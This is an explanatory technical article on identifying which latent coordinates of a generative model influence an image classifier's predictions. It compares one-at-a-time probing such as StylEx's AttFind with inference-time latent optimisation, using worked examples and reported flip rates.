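# Finding the latent coordinates that drive an image classifier by probing and inference-time optimisation: cost and reliability

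## What does it mean for a latent coordinate to influence an image classifier?

An image classifier takes in the pixels of an image and computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, such as "smiling" and "not smiling". It then converts the logits into probabilities and predicts the class with the highest probability. The output does not show which features of the image produced it. One way to find out is to edit the image and see how the score changes. A second neural network, the generator, can redraw the image with small differences. It builds every image from a list of numbers, called latent coordinates, so a person can trace each difference to particular coordinates. A coordinate influences the classifier if changing it changes the score.

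### From photograph to score

Suppose x is a photograph of a serious face and the classifier f detects smiles. An encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, converts x into a latent code z. The set of all such codes is the latent space. The generator G turns z back into an image, G(z), which should look like x, and f scores that image. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) writes the chain from code to score as f(G(z)). An edit replaces z with a slightly different code z′ without changing the generator or the classifier.

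The rebuilt image always differs slightly from the photograph. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why edits in latent space have often been less faithful than edits made directly on the image, since encoding and decoding can alter regions that should stay the same. The effect of an edit should therefore be measured between two generated images, by comparing f(G(z)) before the edit with f(G(z′)) after it. Comparing the edited image with the original photograph would count reconstruction errors as effects of the edit.

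### Why edit the code and not the pixels

The most common visual explanations are heatmaps, which colour the image regions that most affect a classifier's decision. *Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) points out that heatmaps work poorly for attributes that have no fixed location, such as size or colour, and that they show where a change would affect the decision but not what the change would have to be. For example, a heatmap that highlights a cat's eyes does not show whether the classifier responds to their colour, their shape or the width of the pupils.

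A counterfactual shows the change itself. It is an edited version of an image, close to the original, that the classifier assigns to another class. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) gives a medical case: for a person whose retina looks healthy, how would the scan have had to look for the classifier to call it diseased? The idea goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who proposed it for automated decisions in general. Their search looks for the image x that minimises

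r(x₀, x) + λ · ℓ(f(x), y′)

where x₀ is the original, r measures the distance from it, y′ is the desired class, ℓ is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier moves towards y′, and λ sets how much the penalty counts against the distance.

The formula does not require the change to be visible. A search that can alter pixels freely tends to produce an adversarial example, an image that the classifier puts in the wrong class because of a change too small for people to notice. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses a common size limit of 8/255, so no colour value in the image moves by more than 8 of its 255 steps. It reports that a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, falls from 94.78% on ordinary test images to 0% under attack within that limit. More than a decade of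 work on defences has not closed the gap with human vision.

Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about what separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) argues that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in whether the change means something to people. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) argues that they also differ formally, in their relation to the true label and in how strictly the edited image must stay close to the original. An adversarial example is misclassified by definition, whereas a classifier that labels a face as smiling after an edit has made it smile is correct. For explanation, though, Browne and Swift's criterion is the one that matters, because an edit nobody can see doesn't explain the prediction, even if it reliably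 changes it.

Editing an image through a generator makes it harder to change a classifier's output without visibly changing the image. A colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels holds 3,145,728 numbers, and an attacker can change each one slightly. A latent code for the same image may hold only a few thousand, and nearly any code near a real one produces a plausible picture. This protection is only partial because, as Zaher and colleagues stress, a capable generator can also produce natural-looking images that mislead a classifier. Changing a few coordinates is also preferable to making many small changes. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a face already on the border between "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to a mixture of unrelated pixels would tip it over the border, but a decisive change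 to the mouth alone would be far easier to understand.

### The latent spaces of StyleGAN2

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, describe a rapid shift from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained against a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, towards diffusion and flow-matching models, which turn noise into an image step by step. StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2020, is still the clearest example of what a single coordinate does. He and Gori (2026) chose it for medical images in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* because of its image quality and well-structured latent space.

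StyleGAN2 starts from 512 random numbers, the code z. A stack of fully connected layers turns z into a second list of 512 numbers, w. Each layer of the generator then applies its own learned linear map (plus a constant) to w to get one style value for each of its channels. A channel is one of the feature maps that a layer computes, and its style value scales the channel's input. Together, the style values make up StyleSpace. Researchers also use a space named W+, in which every layer receives a separate w. The sizes below are for the full-resolution generator, which makes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels.

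| Latent space | Coordinates | What one coordinate reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | the whole generator, by way of w |
| W | 512 | every layer |
| W+ | 9,216 (18 × 512) | one layer |
| StyleSpace (S) | 9,088 | one channel of one layer |

Of the 9,088 style values, 6,048 act on feature maps. The other 3,040 act on the small blocks that convert feature maps to colours. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman found in *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) that these 3,040 values change colour without affecting any particular part of the picture.

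The last column of the table shows why most coordinate searches use StyleSpace. A coordinate of W or W+ feeds many channels at once, so it usually changes several visible features together, which is called entanglement. Wu and colleagues measured the difference on a generator of faces. They sampled 500,000 codes, had 40 attribute classifiers label the resulting images, and scored how close each coordinate came to capturing a single attribute, with 1 as the maximum. Z scored 0.31, W 0.54 and StyleSpace 0.75. In a separate comparison on other images, W+ scored 0.54 and StyleSpace 0.63. Some StyleSpace channels control a specific attribute, such as channel 501 of layer 6 for smiling and channel 286 of layer 11 for grey hair. But they found such single controls for only 16 of the 26 attributes they examined. There was none for "young", and changing apparent age took several coordinates, including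 those for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair.

An edit that changes several coordinates together in fixed proportions follows a latent direction. Changing coordinate i of a code s by an amount a gives s + a·eᵢ, where eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Moving along a direction v gives s + a·v, where v may have thousands of non-zero entries. Whether an edit changes one coordinate or follows a direction depends on the space. The maps from w to the style values are linear apart from a constant, so one coordinate of W is a direction in StyleSpace. *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses directions throughout, restricting them to combinations that alter, say, the mouth and leave the rest of the face alone. A direction can express a feature that no single coordinate captures, but it can also change unintended features. With InterFaceGAN, an earlier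 method that finds one direction per attribute, Wu and colleagues saw that the grey-hair edit also added wrinkles.

### Two definitions of influence

Let f now stand for the logit of one class. The direct way to define the influence of coordinate i is as a finite change:

f(G(s + a·eᵢ)) − f(G(s))

A latent coordinate's influence on an image classifier is the new logit minus the old one after changing the coordinate by an amount a and generating the image again. The definition has to specify a, because doubling it seldom doubles the effect. There is also a limit to how large a can be, as Wu and colleagues warn that strong edits produce unrealistic images, to which classifiers respond erratically.

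The other definition uses the gradient, ∂f(G(s))/∂sᵢ, the rate at which the logit changes with the coordinate. For small enough a, the finite change is close to a times the gradient. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) uses both measures, but for changes to the classifier's own internal features, without generating an image.

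The gradient and the effect of a finite change can differ greatly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the curve f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply near x = 0 and is almost flat by x = 1. If x is a latent coordinate and the curve is the logit, changing x from 1 to 0 lowers the logit by 0.993. The gradient at x = 1 is 0.034, so it predicts a drop about thirty times too small. The gradient at x = 0 is 5, so it overestimates the effect of a full step up to x = 1, which adds only 0.993. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a more extreme example, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat, so that the gradient beyond that point is zero. These errors come from taking the gradient at a single point, so Sundararajan, Taly and Yan instead add up the gradient along the whole path from one value to the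 other. On Sarpong and Commey's curve this gives 0.993, which equals the finite change.

This kind of flattening, called saturation, also occurs in real image networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports a test in which thirty photographs were scaled from black to full brightness and fed to Inception, a large image classifier. For most of them, the probability of the top class levelled off by about a fifth of full brightness. The test varied pixels, so it applies to latent coordinates only by analogy. It also tracked probabilities, which flatten partly because of how they are calculated from logits. In a two-class classifier, raising a logit from 0 to 2 takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 4 to 6 takes the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. Wu and colleagues measured changes in the logit for this reason. A lipstick classifier gave nearly the same probability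 for light and heavy lipstick, although the logits differed.

### One image or many

Both definitions refer to one image, so they give a local explanation, an account of a single prediction. A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves over a set of images, usually by averaging each coordinate's influence across the set. Lang and colleagues produced both kinds of explanation for a classifier of perceived age. The five coordinates that most changed one face's score were not the five with the largest average effect.

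An average can also hide influence. If a coordinate raises the logit by 2 on half the faces and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average influence is zero, even though it affects every face. The average depends on which images are included, too. When Lang and colleagues looked for coordinates that push images towards a class, they averaged only over images that the classifier had assigned to other classes.

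### Two ways to search

Classifier probing changes coordinates one at a time. For each coordinate, the program adds a set amount, generates the image, queries the classifier, records the change in the logit and resets the coordinate. Repeating this over many images produces a table of finite influences to average and rank. AttFind, the search procedure in Lang and colleagues' system StylEx, works this way. Probing requires only the classifier's output, but a single pass can miss coordinates that matter only in combination.

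Inference-time optimisation, which researchers often call latent optimisation, adjusts all the coordinates together and starts afresh for each image. In the plain form that Zaher and colleagues describe, every step computes the gradient of the penalty ℓ with respect to the code and moves the code a little way against it:

z ← z − η · ∇ℓ(f(G(z)), y′)

where η is the step size. The search stops when the classifier gives the class y′. What comes out is an edited image, and a reader who wants coordinates has to compare the first code with the last. The coordinates that moved furthest need not be the most influential, since some can travel a long way to little effect. Saturation matters here too, because a coordinate on a flat stretch of the curve has almost no gradient and hardly moves.

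In machine learning, "probing" can also mean training a small classifier on a network's internal numbers to see what information they contain. For example, *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the latent codes of a generative model for CIFAR-10 predicted the right class 50.26% of the time, and a nonlinear probe 66.58%. Such a test shows that the codes contain information about the class, but it doesn't involve editing images or show whether any other classifier uses that information.

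### What a reader may want from a coordinate

A coordinate with a large measured influence can still be a poor explanation. Sarpong and Commey treat faithfulness, stability and plausibility to people as separate properties of methods that assign credit to input features, and note that a method can do well on one and fail another. The same distinctions apply to latent coordinates.

Stability means that a repeated search, perhaps with another sample of images or a retrained generator, finds the same coordinate or at least the same visible feature. People should also be able to recognise what the coordinate changes. Lang and colleagues give the example of a coordinate that dilates the pupils of some cats and shortens the ears of others, which would be hard to name even if it moved the logit strongly. Faithfulness means that the classifier uses the feature people see changing, rather than something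 else the generator added in the same edit. This is the hardest property to check. If an edit for grey hair also adds wrinkles, an age classifier's score may well rise, but the rise alone is not enough to tell which of the two caused it.

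## How does probing one coordinate at a time find the influential ones?

Classifier probing in StyleSpace builds on earlier photo-editing work that looked for the channel controlling a given attribute. Wu and colleagues did this without changing any channels. They collected images that show an attribute, such as grey hair, and ranked channels by how unusual their values were in those images. StylEx, the system in *Explaining in Style*, also relies on single channels controlling single attributes, but it ranks channels by how much changing each one moves a classifier's score.

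### Ranking channels without editing an image

The ranking of Wu and colleagues starts from the whole population of images that the generator can make. For each channel they record the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its style value over that population. If the channel has the value s in an example image, the normalised difference is

δ = (s − μ) / σ

or the number of standard deviations by which the example departs from the norm. The channel's score for the attribute is then

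θ = |mean of δ| / standard deviation of δ

with both quantities taken over the example images. A channel scores highly if the examples all depart from the norm in the same direction and by a similar amount. Suppose three portraits of grey-haired people have differences of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 in one channel and 0.5, 1.5 and 4.0 in another. Both channels average 2.0, but the steady one scores 10 and the erratic one about 1.1.

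Lang and colleagues later used this ranking as a baseline and described it as a comparison between images with different labels. The original method instead compares examples of the attribute with everything the generator makes, so it needs no counter-examples. This is convenient for an attribute such as blond hair, whose counter-examples would have to cover every other hair colour.

To test the ranking, Wu and colleagues used pretrained classifiers to pick out 1,000 strong examples of each of 26 attributes, then inspected the 30 highest-scoring channels for each by hand. They found single-channel controls for 16 attributes, and for 14 of those the top-ranked channel was one. With only 20 examples each of smiles, sideburns and grey hair, a known control still appeared among the top five channels more than 92% of the time, provided the search covered only channels that act on the right part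 of the face. They identified those channels by computing which parts of the picture each channel affects and comparing them with a map of the hair, mouth and other regions. In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels acted consistently on one region.

A high score shows only a correlation, which is why the inspection by hand was necessary. For example, a channel that controls wrinkles may well have unusual values in portraits of grey-haired people, because they often have wrinkles too. The ranking can also miss existing controls. It found no channel for arched or bushy eyebrows, although Wu and colleagues had located one for each with their region maps.

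A more basic limitation for explaining a classifier is that the ranking uses the classifier only for labels and does not check its score after an edit. If an age classifier does not use hair, a channel could turn the hair grey in every portrait without changing the score, and the ranking would not show this.

### Training the generator with the classifier

In StylEx, Lang and colleagues edit images and query the classifier, but they also train a new generator for each classifier they want to explain. An ordinary generator learns to make realistic images, and a retinal scan can look realistic without the small deposits that indicate disease. If the generator never draws those deposits, no coordinate can add or remove them, and searching the coordinates won't reveal that the classifier responds to them.

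Training runs on real images. The program takes the latent code E(x) of an image x and appends C(x), the classifier's output for that image. The generator's linear maps turn the combined list into style values, from which the generator draws a reconstruction:

x′ = G[E(x), C(x)]

Training updates the encoder, the generator and a discriminator (a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones) together, but leaves the classifier unchanged. With two classes, the encoder supplies 512 numbers and the classifier two, so every style value is a weighted sum of these 514 numbers plus a constant. Lang and colleagues added the classifier's output to make more of the coordinates relevant to its decision, but a coordinate might then pass on the supplied score rather than a feature of the image.

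Training minimises the sum of an adversarial loss, a regularisation term, a reconstruction loss and a classifier loss. The reconstruction loss has three parts, which the table lists separately.

| Term | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | logistic loss | images that the discriminator recognises as generated |
| Path regularisation | taken from StyleGAN2 | equal steps in the code that change the image by very unequal amounts |
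| Pixels | ‖x′ − x‖₁ | differences in colour values |
| Perceptual | LPIPS(x, x′) | differences in the features that a pretrained network computes from the two images |
| Code | ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁ | a reconstruction that the encoder maps to a different code |
| Classifier | D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)] | a reconstruction that the classifier scores differently |

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the classifier gives a scan a 90% probability of disease but gives the reconstruction only 60%, the penalty is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. A reconstruction that leaves out a few tiny deposits differs from the original in very few pixels, so the omission barely raises the pixel term. Lang and Mosseri (2022) explain in *Introducing StylEx* that the classifier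 term is there because visual similarity alone may not preserve the details a medical classifier depends on.

The published formula adds the terms without weights. van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt the system after corresponding with Lang and list a weight of 1 for the pixel term and 0.1 for the perceptual and code terms. They also learned that Lang's team had tried two ways of training. One used only codes from the encoder, and the other alternated these with codes made from random numbers. The random codes have no original image to reconstruct, so only the adversarial loss applies to them. Van de Geijn and colleagues could not establish which method produced the published results. In their small trial on images of handwritten digits, training converged only when it used encoder codes alone.

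### AttFind, step by step

Once the generator is ready, AttFind searches its StyleSpace. It takes a class y, a set of images that the classifier assigns to y, a threshold t and a maximum number M of coordinates to return. Let f be the logit of class y, I an image and Ĩ the same image with one coordinate changed.

1. For each image and each coordinate not yet chosen, change the coordinate in one direction, generate the image and record the drop in the logit, Δ = f(I) − f(Ĩ). Reset the coordinate and do the same in the other direction.
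2. Average the drops over the images, separately for each coordinate and direction.
3. If both directions of a coordinate have a positive average, meaning that both lower the logit, set both averages to zero.
4. Choose the coordinate and direction with the largest average drop.
5. Remove every image on which this choice lowered the logit by more than t. These images count as explained.
6. Return to the first step with the images that remain.

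Δ measures a drop, so it has the opposite sign to influence as defined earlier. The procedure looks for changes that push images out of their class and returns the coordinates and the direction to move each one.

Each round starts again from the unedited images, so the individual drops stay the same and only the averages change. A program can therefore measure all the drops once and store them. CAMP-eXplain-AI's *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), a reimplementation for chest X-rays that includes functions from the original StylEx notebook, does this.

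The six steps do not specify how far to move a coordinate. The code from CAMP-eXplain-AI finds the lowest and highest values of each coordinate over a sample of 256 images. It then shifts the coordinate towards each extreme by 2.5 times the distance to it. If a coordinate ranges from −1 to 3 in the sample and is 1 in a particular image, the code tries −4 and 6, both well outside the observed range. In an image where the coordinate is already 3, the upward step has length zero and the downward step goes to −7. The average drop for a coordinate therefore combines steps of different lengths, and one unusual image in the sample can lengthen the steps for all the others.

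The third step, which Lang and colleagues explain only in a footnote, discards coordinates with an "inconsistent change direction". If widening and narrowing the eyes both lowered the logit for "cat", a reader could not tell from the coordinate which direction is less cat-like.

The prose and the printed loop give different stopping rules. In the prose, the search ends when no images are left or when it has found M coordinates. The printed loop continues while the number of coordinates is below M *or* images remain, so it ends only when both conditions hold. Suppose M is 10 and four coordinates explain every image. The search described in the prose returns those four, but the printed loop continues and has to average over an empty set. Replacing "or" with "and" would make the loop match the prose.

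The selection function that CAMP-eXplain-AI marks as coming from the original work follows neither rule. It stops when it has the requested number of coordinates, even if images remain. For each image, it also adds up the effects of the coordinates chosen so far and removes the image when the total reaches a limit, 0.2 by default. Two coordinates with effects of 0.12 each would therefore remove an image, whereas the printed algorithm requires a single coordinate to exceed the threshold.

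The function also computes averages differently from the printed algorithm. It replaces negative effects with zero before averaging and has no rule against coordinates that work in both directions. The coordinate in the earlier example has an effect of 2 on half the images and −2 on the other half, so its average is zero under the printed algorithm and 1 under the function. The two versions of AttFind can therefore return different coordinates from the same measurements.

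### Why a strong coordinate can go unlisted

A small example shows how removing explained images affects the result. Three images, A, B and C, belong to the same class, and the threshold is 1. The table gives the drop in the logit for three coordinates, each moved in its better direction. Moving any of them in the opposite direction raises the logit, so the rule in the third step does not apply.

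| Coordinate | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.30 |
| s2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.17 |
| s3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.53 |

AttFind first chooses s1, which has the largest average effect. Changing s1 lowers the logit by more than 1 on A and B, so AttFind removes both images from the set. Only C remains, and on C the effect is 1.5 for s3 and 0.2 for s2. AttFind therefore chooses s3, removes C and ends the search. It returns s1 and s3 but not s2, even though s2 has the second-largest average effect and would have explained A and B just as well.

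This behaviour is useful when two coordinates do nearly the same thing. Wu and colleagues warn that some of the channels they counted as meaningful may control similar things, such as the size of the lips, so a plain ranking by average effect could put several near-duplicates at the top. But the drops alone do not show whether s1 and s2 change the same feature. If s1 thickened the eyebrows and s2 added glasses, a reader of the list would not learn that the classifier also responds strongly to glasses.

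Small changes in the numbers can also change the outcome. If the effect of s1 on A were 1.5 instead of 2.0, its average would fall to 1.13, and AttFind would choose s2 instead. The threshold matters too. If it were 1.9, choosing s1 would remove only A. Over B and C, s2 would then average 0.95 and s3 would average 0.80, so AttFind would choose s2 next and then s3. All three coordinates would be on the list, but B and C would remain unexplained. An AttFind list is best read as a set of coordinates that together affect many of the images. A coordinate's absence from the list is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the corresponding feature.

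### Explaining a single image

To explain one prediction, Lang and colleagues use one of two methods to choose among the coordinates that AttFind returned. One method, independent selection, changes each coordinate separately, measures the effect on the classifier's output for the image, and returns the k coordinates with the largest effects. The reader sees k edited images, each with one coordinate changed.

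Van de Geijn and colleagues reimplemented Independent selection for the perceived-age classifier. On one face, the largest effects came from adding glasses, whitening the hair, covering the neck, raising the hairline and making white hair shinier. Across 250 images, the leading coordinates changed skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. Glasses and hair colour appear on both lists, but the general list omits covering the neck, which mattered for this person.

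Subset selection looks for several coordinates that change the prediction together. Testing every combination of k coordinates would take 2ᵏ edits, or more than a thousand for k = 10, so the search is greedy. It applies the most influential change, then tests each remaining coordinate on the edited image and adds the best one. It repeats this until the predicted class flips. In an example from Lang and colleagues, three changes to a leaf each altered the probability of "healthy" only slightly, but together they flipped the classification.

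Independent selection can support a statement about one change, such as "with thinner eyebrows, this face would have scored as younger". Subset selection supports a statement about several changes together, such as "with these three changes, the classifier would have called this leaf healthy", without implying that any one of them would have been enough.

### How often the edits change the prediction

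*Explaining in Style* names the features that the top coordinates change. For cats and dogs, they are an open mouth, dropped or pointed ears, and the outline and shape of the eyes. For diseased leaves they include spots and a rotten tip, and for retinal scans, several kinds of deposit and bleeding. The search also worked on a classifier of 200 bird species, where the leading coordinates for Brewer's blackbird changed the belly, the upper parts and the wing pattern. Lang and Mosseri stress that these features describe the classifier and may not describe reality. An age classifier that responds to eyebrow thickness has learned a pattern in its training photographs that may not hold for older people in general.

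A large drop in the logit does not guarantee a change of class. Suppose an edit lowers the "cat" logit from 3 to 1 and the "dog" logit from 2 to −1. The drop of 2 would count as an explanation at a threshold of 1, but the lead of "cat" over "dog" has grown from 1 to 2. Lang and colleagues therefore measured the flip rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes after the edit. For each classifier, they applied up to ten of the leading changes together to 1,000 random images. All the classifiers used MobileNet, a compact image network architecture, and reached at least 95% accuracy on their test sets.

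The comparison covers three variants. Two use an ordinary StyleGAN2, one with the value-based ranking of Wu and colleagues and the other with AttFind. The third, the full system, applies AttFind to a generator trained with the classifier. The retinal classifier detects diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The classifiers that gained most from training the generator with the classifier come first in the table.

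| Classifier | Value-based ranking, ordinary generator | AttFind, ordinary generator | AttFind, generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

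On faces, nearly all of the improvement comes from the search. Replacing the value-based ranking with AttFind raises the flip rate for perceived age from 16.9% to 93.0%. Training the generator with the classifier adds only 0.9 percentage points for perceived age and 0.5 for perceived gender, differences small enough to depend on the choice of images. An ordinary face generator already draws glasses, wrinkles and eyebrows well, and the remaining problem is finding the right coordinates. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older value-based ranking, which Wu and colleagues designed for photo editing, not for changing a classifier's decision.

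For wild cats and retinas, training the generator with the classifier makes a larger difference than the search. For leaves, the search adds 43.6 percentage points and the training adds another 33.0. Without this training, the retinal generator produced only images that the classifier labelled healthy, so no change to its coordinates could produce a diseased eye. The 0% in both columns therefore reflects the generator's limits, regardless of how good the search was. Training with the classifier removed this obstacle and raised the figure to 100%.

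The experiment does not show whether the gain from that training comes from the classifier loss, the appended classifier output or the combination, because the ordinary generator has neither. Testing them separately would be worthwhile because they carry different risks. The loss pushes the generator to preserve details that affect the score, while appending the output gives it the score directly. Van de Geijn and colleagues set out to test the effect of classifier training but ran out of time. The only digit model they trained successfully used a classifier that always output "8", so it effectively had no classifier to learn from.

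With ten changes, the full system's flip rate is lowest for cats and dogs, at 25.0%. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the large visual differences between the two animals, most of which remain after so few changes. With 40 changes, the rate rose to 94%, but a reader learns much less from a flip that takes 40 simultaneous changes than from one that takes three.

More changes can also make the images worse. Another replication, also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained models on three datasets at reduced resolution and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. The distance grew with the number of attributes edited. The coordinates in these models could still flip predictions, but the images were so much poorer than the originals that the replication warns against comparing the results directly. When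 a long list of changes flips a prediction, the classifier may therefore sometimes be responding to an unnatural image.

### What probing one coordinate at a time misses

The rule against coordinates that lower the logit in both directions can discard important ones. A classifier of healthy leaves might respond to a particular shade of green, so that making the leaf either yellower or browner lowers the score. AttFind would then discard the coordinate for leaf colour, even though it matters a great deal. The printed rule also ignores the size of the effects. A coordinate that lowers the logit by an average of 2.0 in one direction and 0.01 in the other is discarded, while one that lowers it by 0.5 in one direction and raises it by 0.01 in the other is kept. A change of 0.01 may well be noise. StyleGAN2 adds random detail to its images, such as the exact position of strands of hair, and Wu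 and colleagues found that these details alone shift a classifier's logits slightly.

Because the rule works on averages, it can remove a coordinate whose direction is clear on every image. Suppose that on half the images, moving the coordinate up lowers the logit by 3 and moving it down raises the logit by 1, and that on the other half the effects are reversed. Both directions then have an average drop of 1, so the rule removes the coordinate, even though it might have been the best one available for explaining one of these images.

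The measured effect also depends on the size of the step. Apart from saturation and the unrealistic images that long steps produce, a logit can fall and then recover along the way, so a probe at the far end records no effect. AttFind takes only one step in each direction, so it cannot detect any of these problems. When Wu and colleagues compared editing methods, they fixed the change in the logit and adjusted the strength of each edit to reach it. They found the strength by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values, and left out images that had not reached the target after 20 attempts. A search for influential coordinates could do the same and rank them by the smallest step that has a given effect. It would need many queries per coordinate instead of two, and bisection works only where the logit changes steadily with the step.

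Joint effects are the hardest to recover. Suppose a leaf image changes class once its logit drops by 2. Coordinate s1 lowers the logit by 0.6, and s2 and s3 lower it by only 0.1 each, but s2 and s3 together lower it by 2.5. Probing ranks s1 at the top and may never list the pair. Even if all three coordinates reach Subset selection, the greedy search starts with s1, gains little from adding s2, and reaches the joint effect only after adding s3. It then returns three changes when s2 and s3 would have been enough. Checking all pairs in advance is rarely practical. The 6,048 feature-map coordinates of a full-resolution StyleGAN2 form more than 18 million pairs, each with four combinations of directions to test on every image.

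One way to look for joint effects is to move many coordinates together along directions chosen beforehand. CAMP-eXplain-AI's code offers this as an alternative to the coordinate search. It computes directions from the generator's weights, moves each image both ways along every direction, and ranks the directions by their average effect on the classifier. Because the classifier plays no part in choosing these directions, they can reveal a joint effect only if one of them happens to combine the right coordinates. They also bring back some of the entanglement that single StyleSpace coordinates reduce. The supplement to *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025), a later method that uses the language model GPT-4 to help define visual attributes, shows edits of several attributes at once as well as single ones.

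## How does inference-time optimisation find influential coordinates?

Inference-time optimisation can find joint effects that probing misses, because it moves all the coordinates together. The leaf image changes class once its logit has dropped by 2. Suppose the joint effect of s2 and s3 builds up smoothly, so that the drop is 0.6·s1 + 0.1·s2 + 0.1·s3 + 2.3·s2·s3. A search that follows the gradient moves mainly along s1 at first, but the slopes along s2 and s3 each get steeper as the other coordinate grows. When the drop reaches 2, s1 has moved by about 0.77 and s2 and s3 by about 0.78 each. The search has found the pair that probing ranked last, but it has also moved s1 unnecessarily. With thousands of coordinates, nearly all of them move at least a little, and someone still has to pick out a short list of the influential ones.

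### The objective and a single step

The search starts from the code z of an image and looks for a code z′ that minimises

ℓ(f(G(z′)), y′) + λ · d(z, z′)

This is the formula of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, with the latent code in place of the image and λ weighting the distance d instead of the classifier penalty ℓ. *Clarity* (Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) uses REVISE, a 2019 method, for comparison. REVISE also searches over codes, but it measures the distance between the two images. Only a distance between codes can penalise changes to individual coordinates.

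For each step, the generator draws G(z′) and the classifier scores it. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network, then runs through the classifier and gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. Running on through the generator, it converts these rates into one gradient per coordinate:

∂ℓ/∂z′ᵢ = Σₚ (∂ℓ/∂xₚ) · (∂xₚ/∂z′ᵢ)

The sum runs over all pixels p. A coordinate gets a large gradient if it changes many pixels in the direction that the classifier responds to. If the classifier also responds to a fine pattern of alternating light and dark pixels, and no coordinate can produce that pattern, its positive and negative terms largely cancel. The optimiser then adds the gradient of the distance term and moves z′ a small step against the total. This requires access to the classifier's internals, which probing does not.

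*Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) tested the simplest version, which has no distance term. The researchers trained an autoencoder (an encoder and a generator that together learn to reproduce images) on handwritten fours and nines. Their program encodes a digit, repeats the gradient step until the classifier's probability is close to a target such as 0.5, and decodes the result. The edits closed the top of a four to make a nine. Gradient descent on the pixels produced scattered noise and changed 77.5% of the pixels on average, compared with 24.2% for Latent-CF. These percentages don't show how many latent coordinates moved.

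Later objectives have more terms. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) keeps the term for distance between codes and adds a perceptual comparison of the two images. It also penalises improbable codes, using a normalising flow, an invertible network that computes how probable a code is for a given class. The classifier term is max(0.55 − p, 0), where p is the probability of the desired class, so it has no effect once p reaches 0.55.

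They tested the method on smiles in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity portraits labelled with 40 attributes. Both the method and REVISE flipped the classification of every image. REVISE found codes that were slightly more probable according to the flow (a log density of −1,909 against −1,951), but its images were far worse, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 443 against 124, so a probable code evidently doesn't guarantee a realistic image. Each extra term also needs a weight, which affects which coordinates move.

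### From a change vector to a list

The search returns a change vector, Δ = z′ − z, with one entry per coordinate. One way to list the influential coordinates is to rank them by the size of their change. Another is to choose a penalty that leaves most entries of Δ at zero. Both lists depend on more than the classifier, as an example with two coordinates shows.

Suppose the logit is 3z₁ + 2.9z₂ and has to rise by 3. An L2 penalty measures the distance as √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²). The shortest change in this sense follows the gradient:

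Δ = 3 · (3, 2.9) / (3² + 2.9²) ≈ (0.52, 0.50)

Both coordinates move by nearly the same amount. An L1 penalty instead measures the distance as |Δ₁| + |Δ₂|. Moving z₁ alone achieves the rise at a distance of 1, moving z₂ alone requires 1.03, and moving both requires something in between. The L1 solution therefore moves z₁ by 1 and leaves z₂ unchanged. The resulting list would include z₁ but omit z₂, even though z₂ matters almost as much.

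If we now measure z₂ in units twice as large, so that a value of 4 becomes 2, the logit becomes 3z₁ + 5.8z₂, although the images and the classifier stay the same. Changing z₂ alone then gives an L1 penalty of only 0.52, so the optimisation selects z₂ and drops z₁. Each row of the table shows a change that raises the logit by 3, with changes to z₂ given in the original units.

| Search | Change in z₁ | Change in z₂ |
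|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| L1 penalty | 1.00 | 0 |
| L2 penalty, z₂ in doubled units | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| L1 penalty, z₂ in doubled units | 0 | 1.03 |
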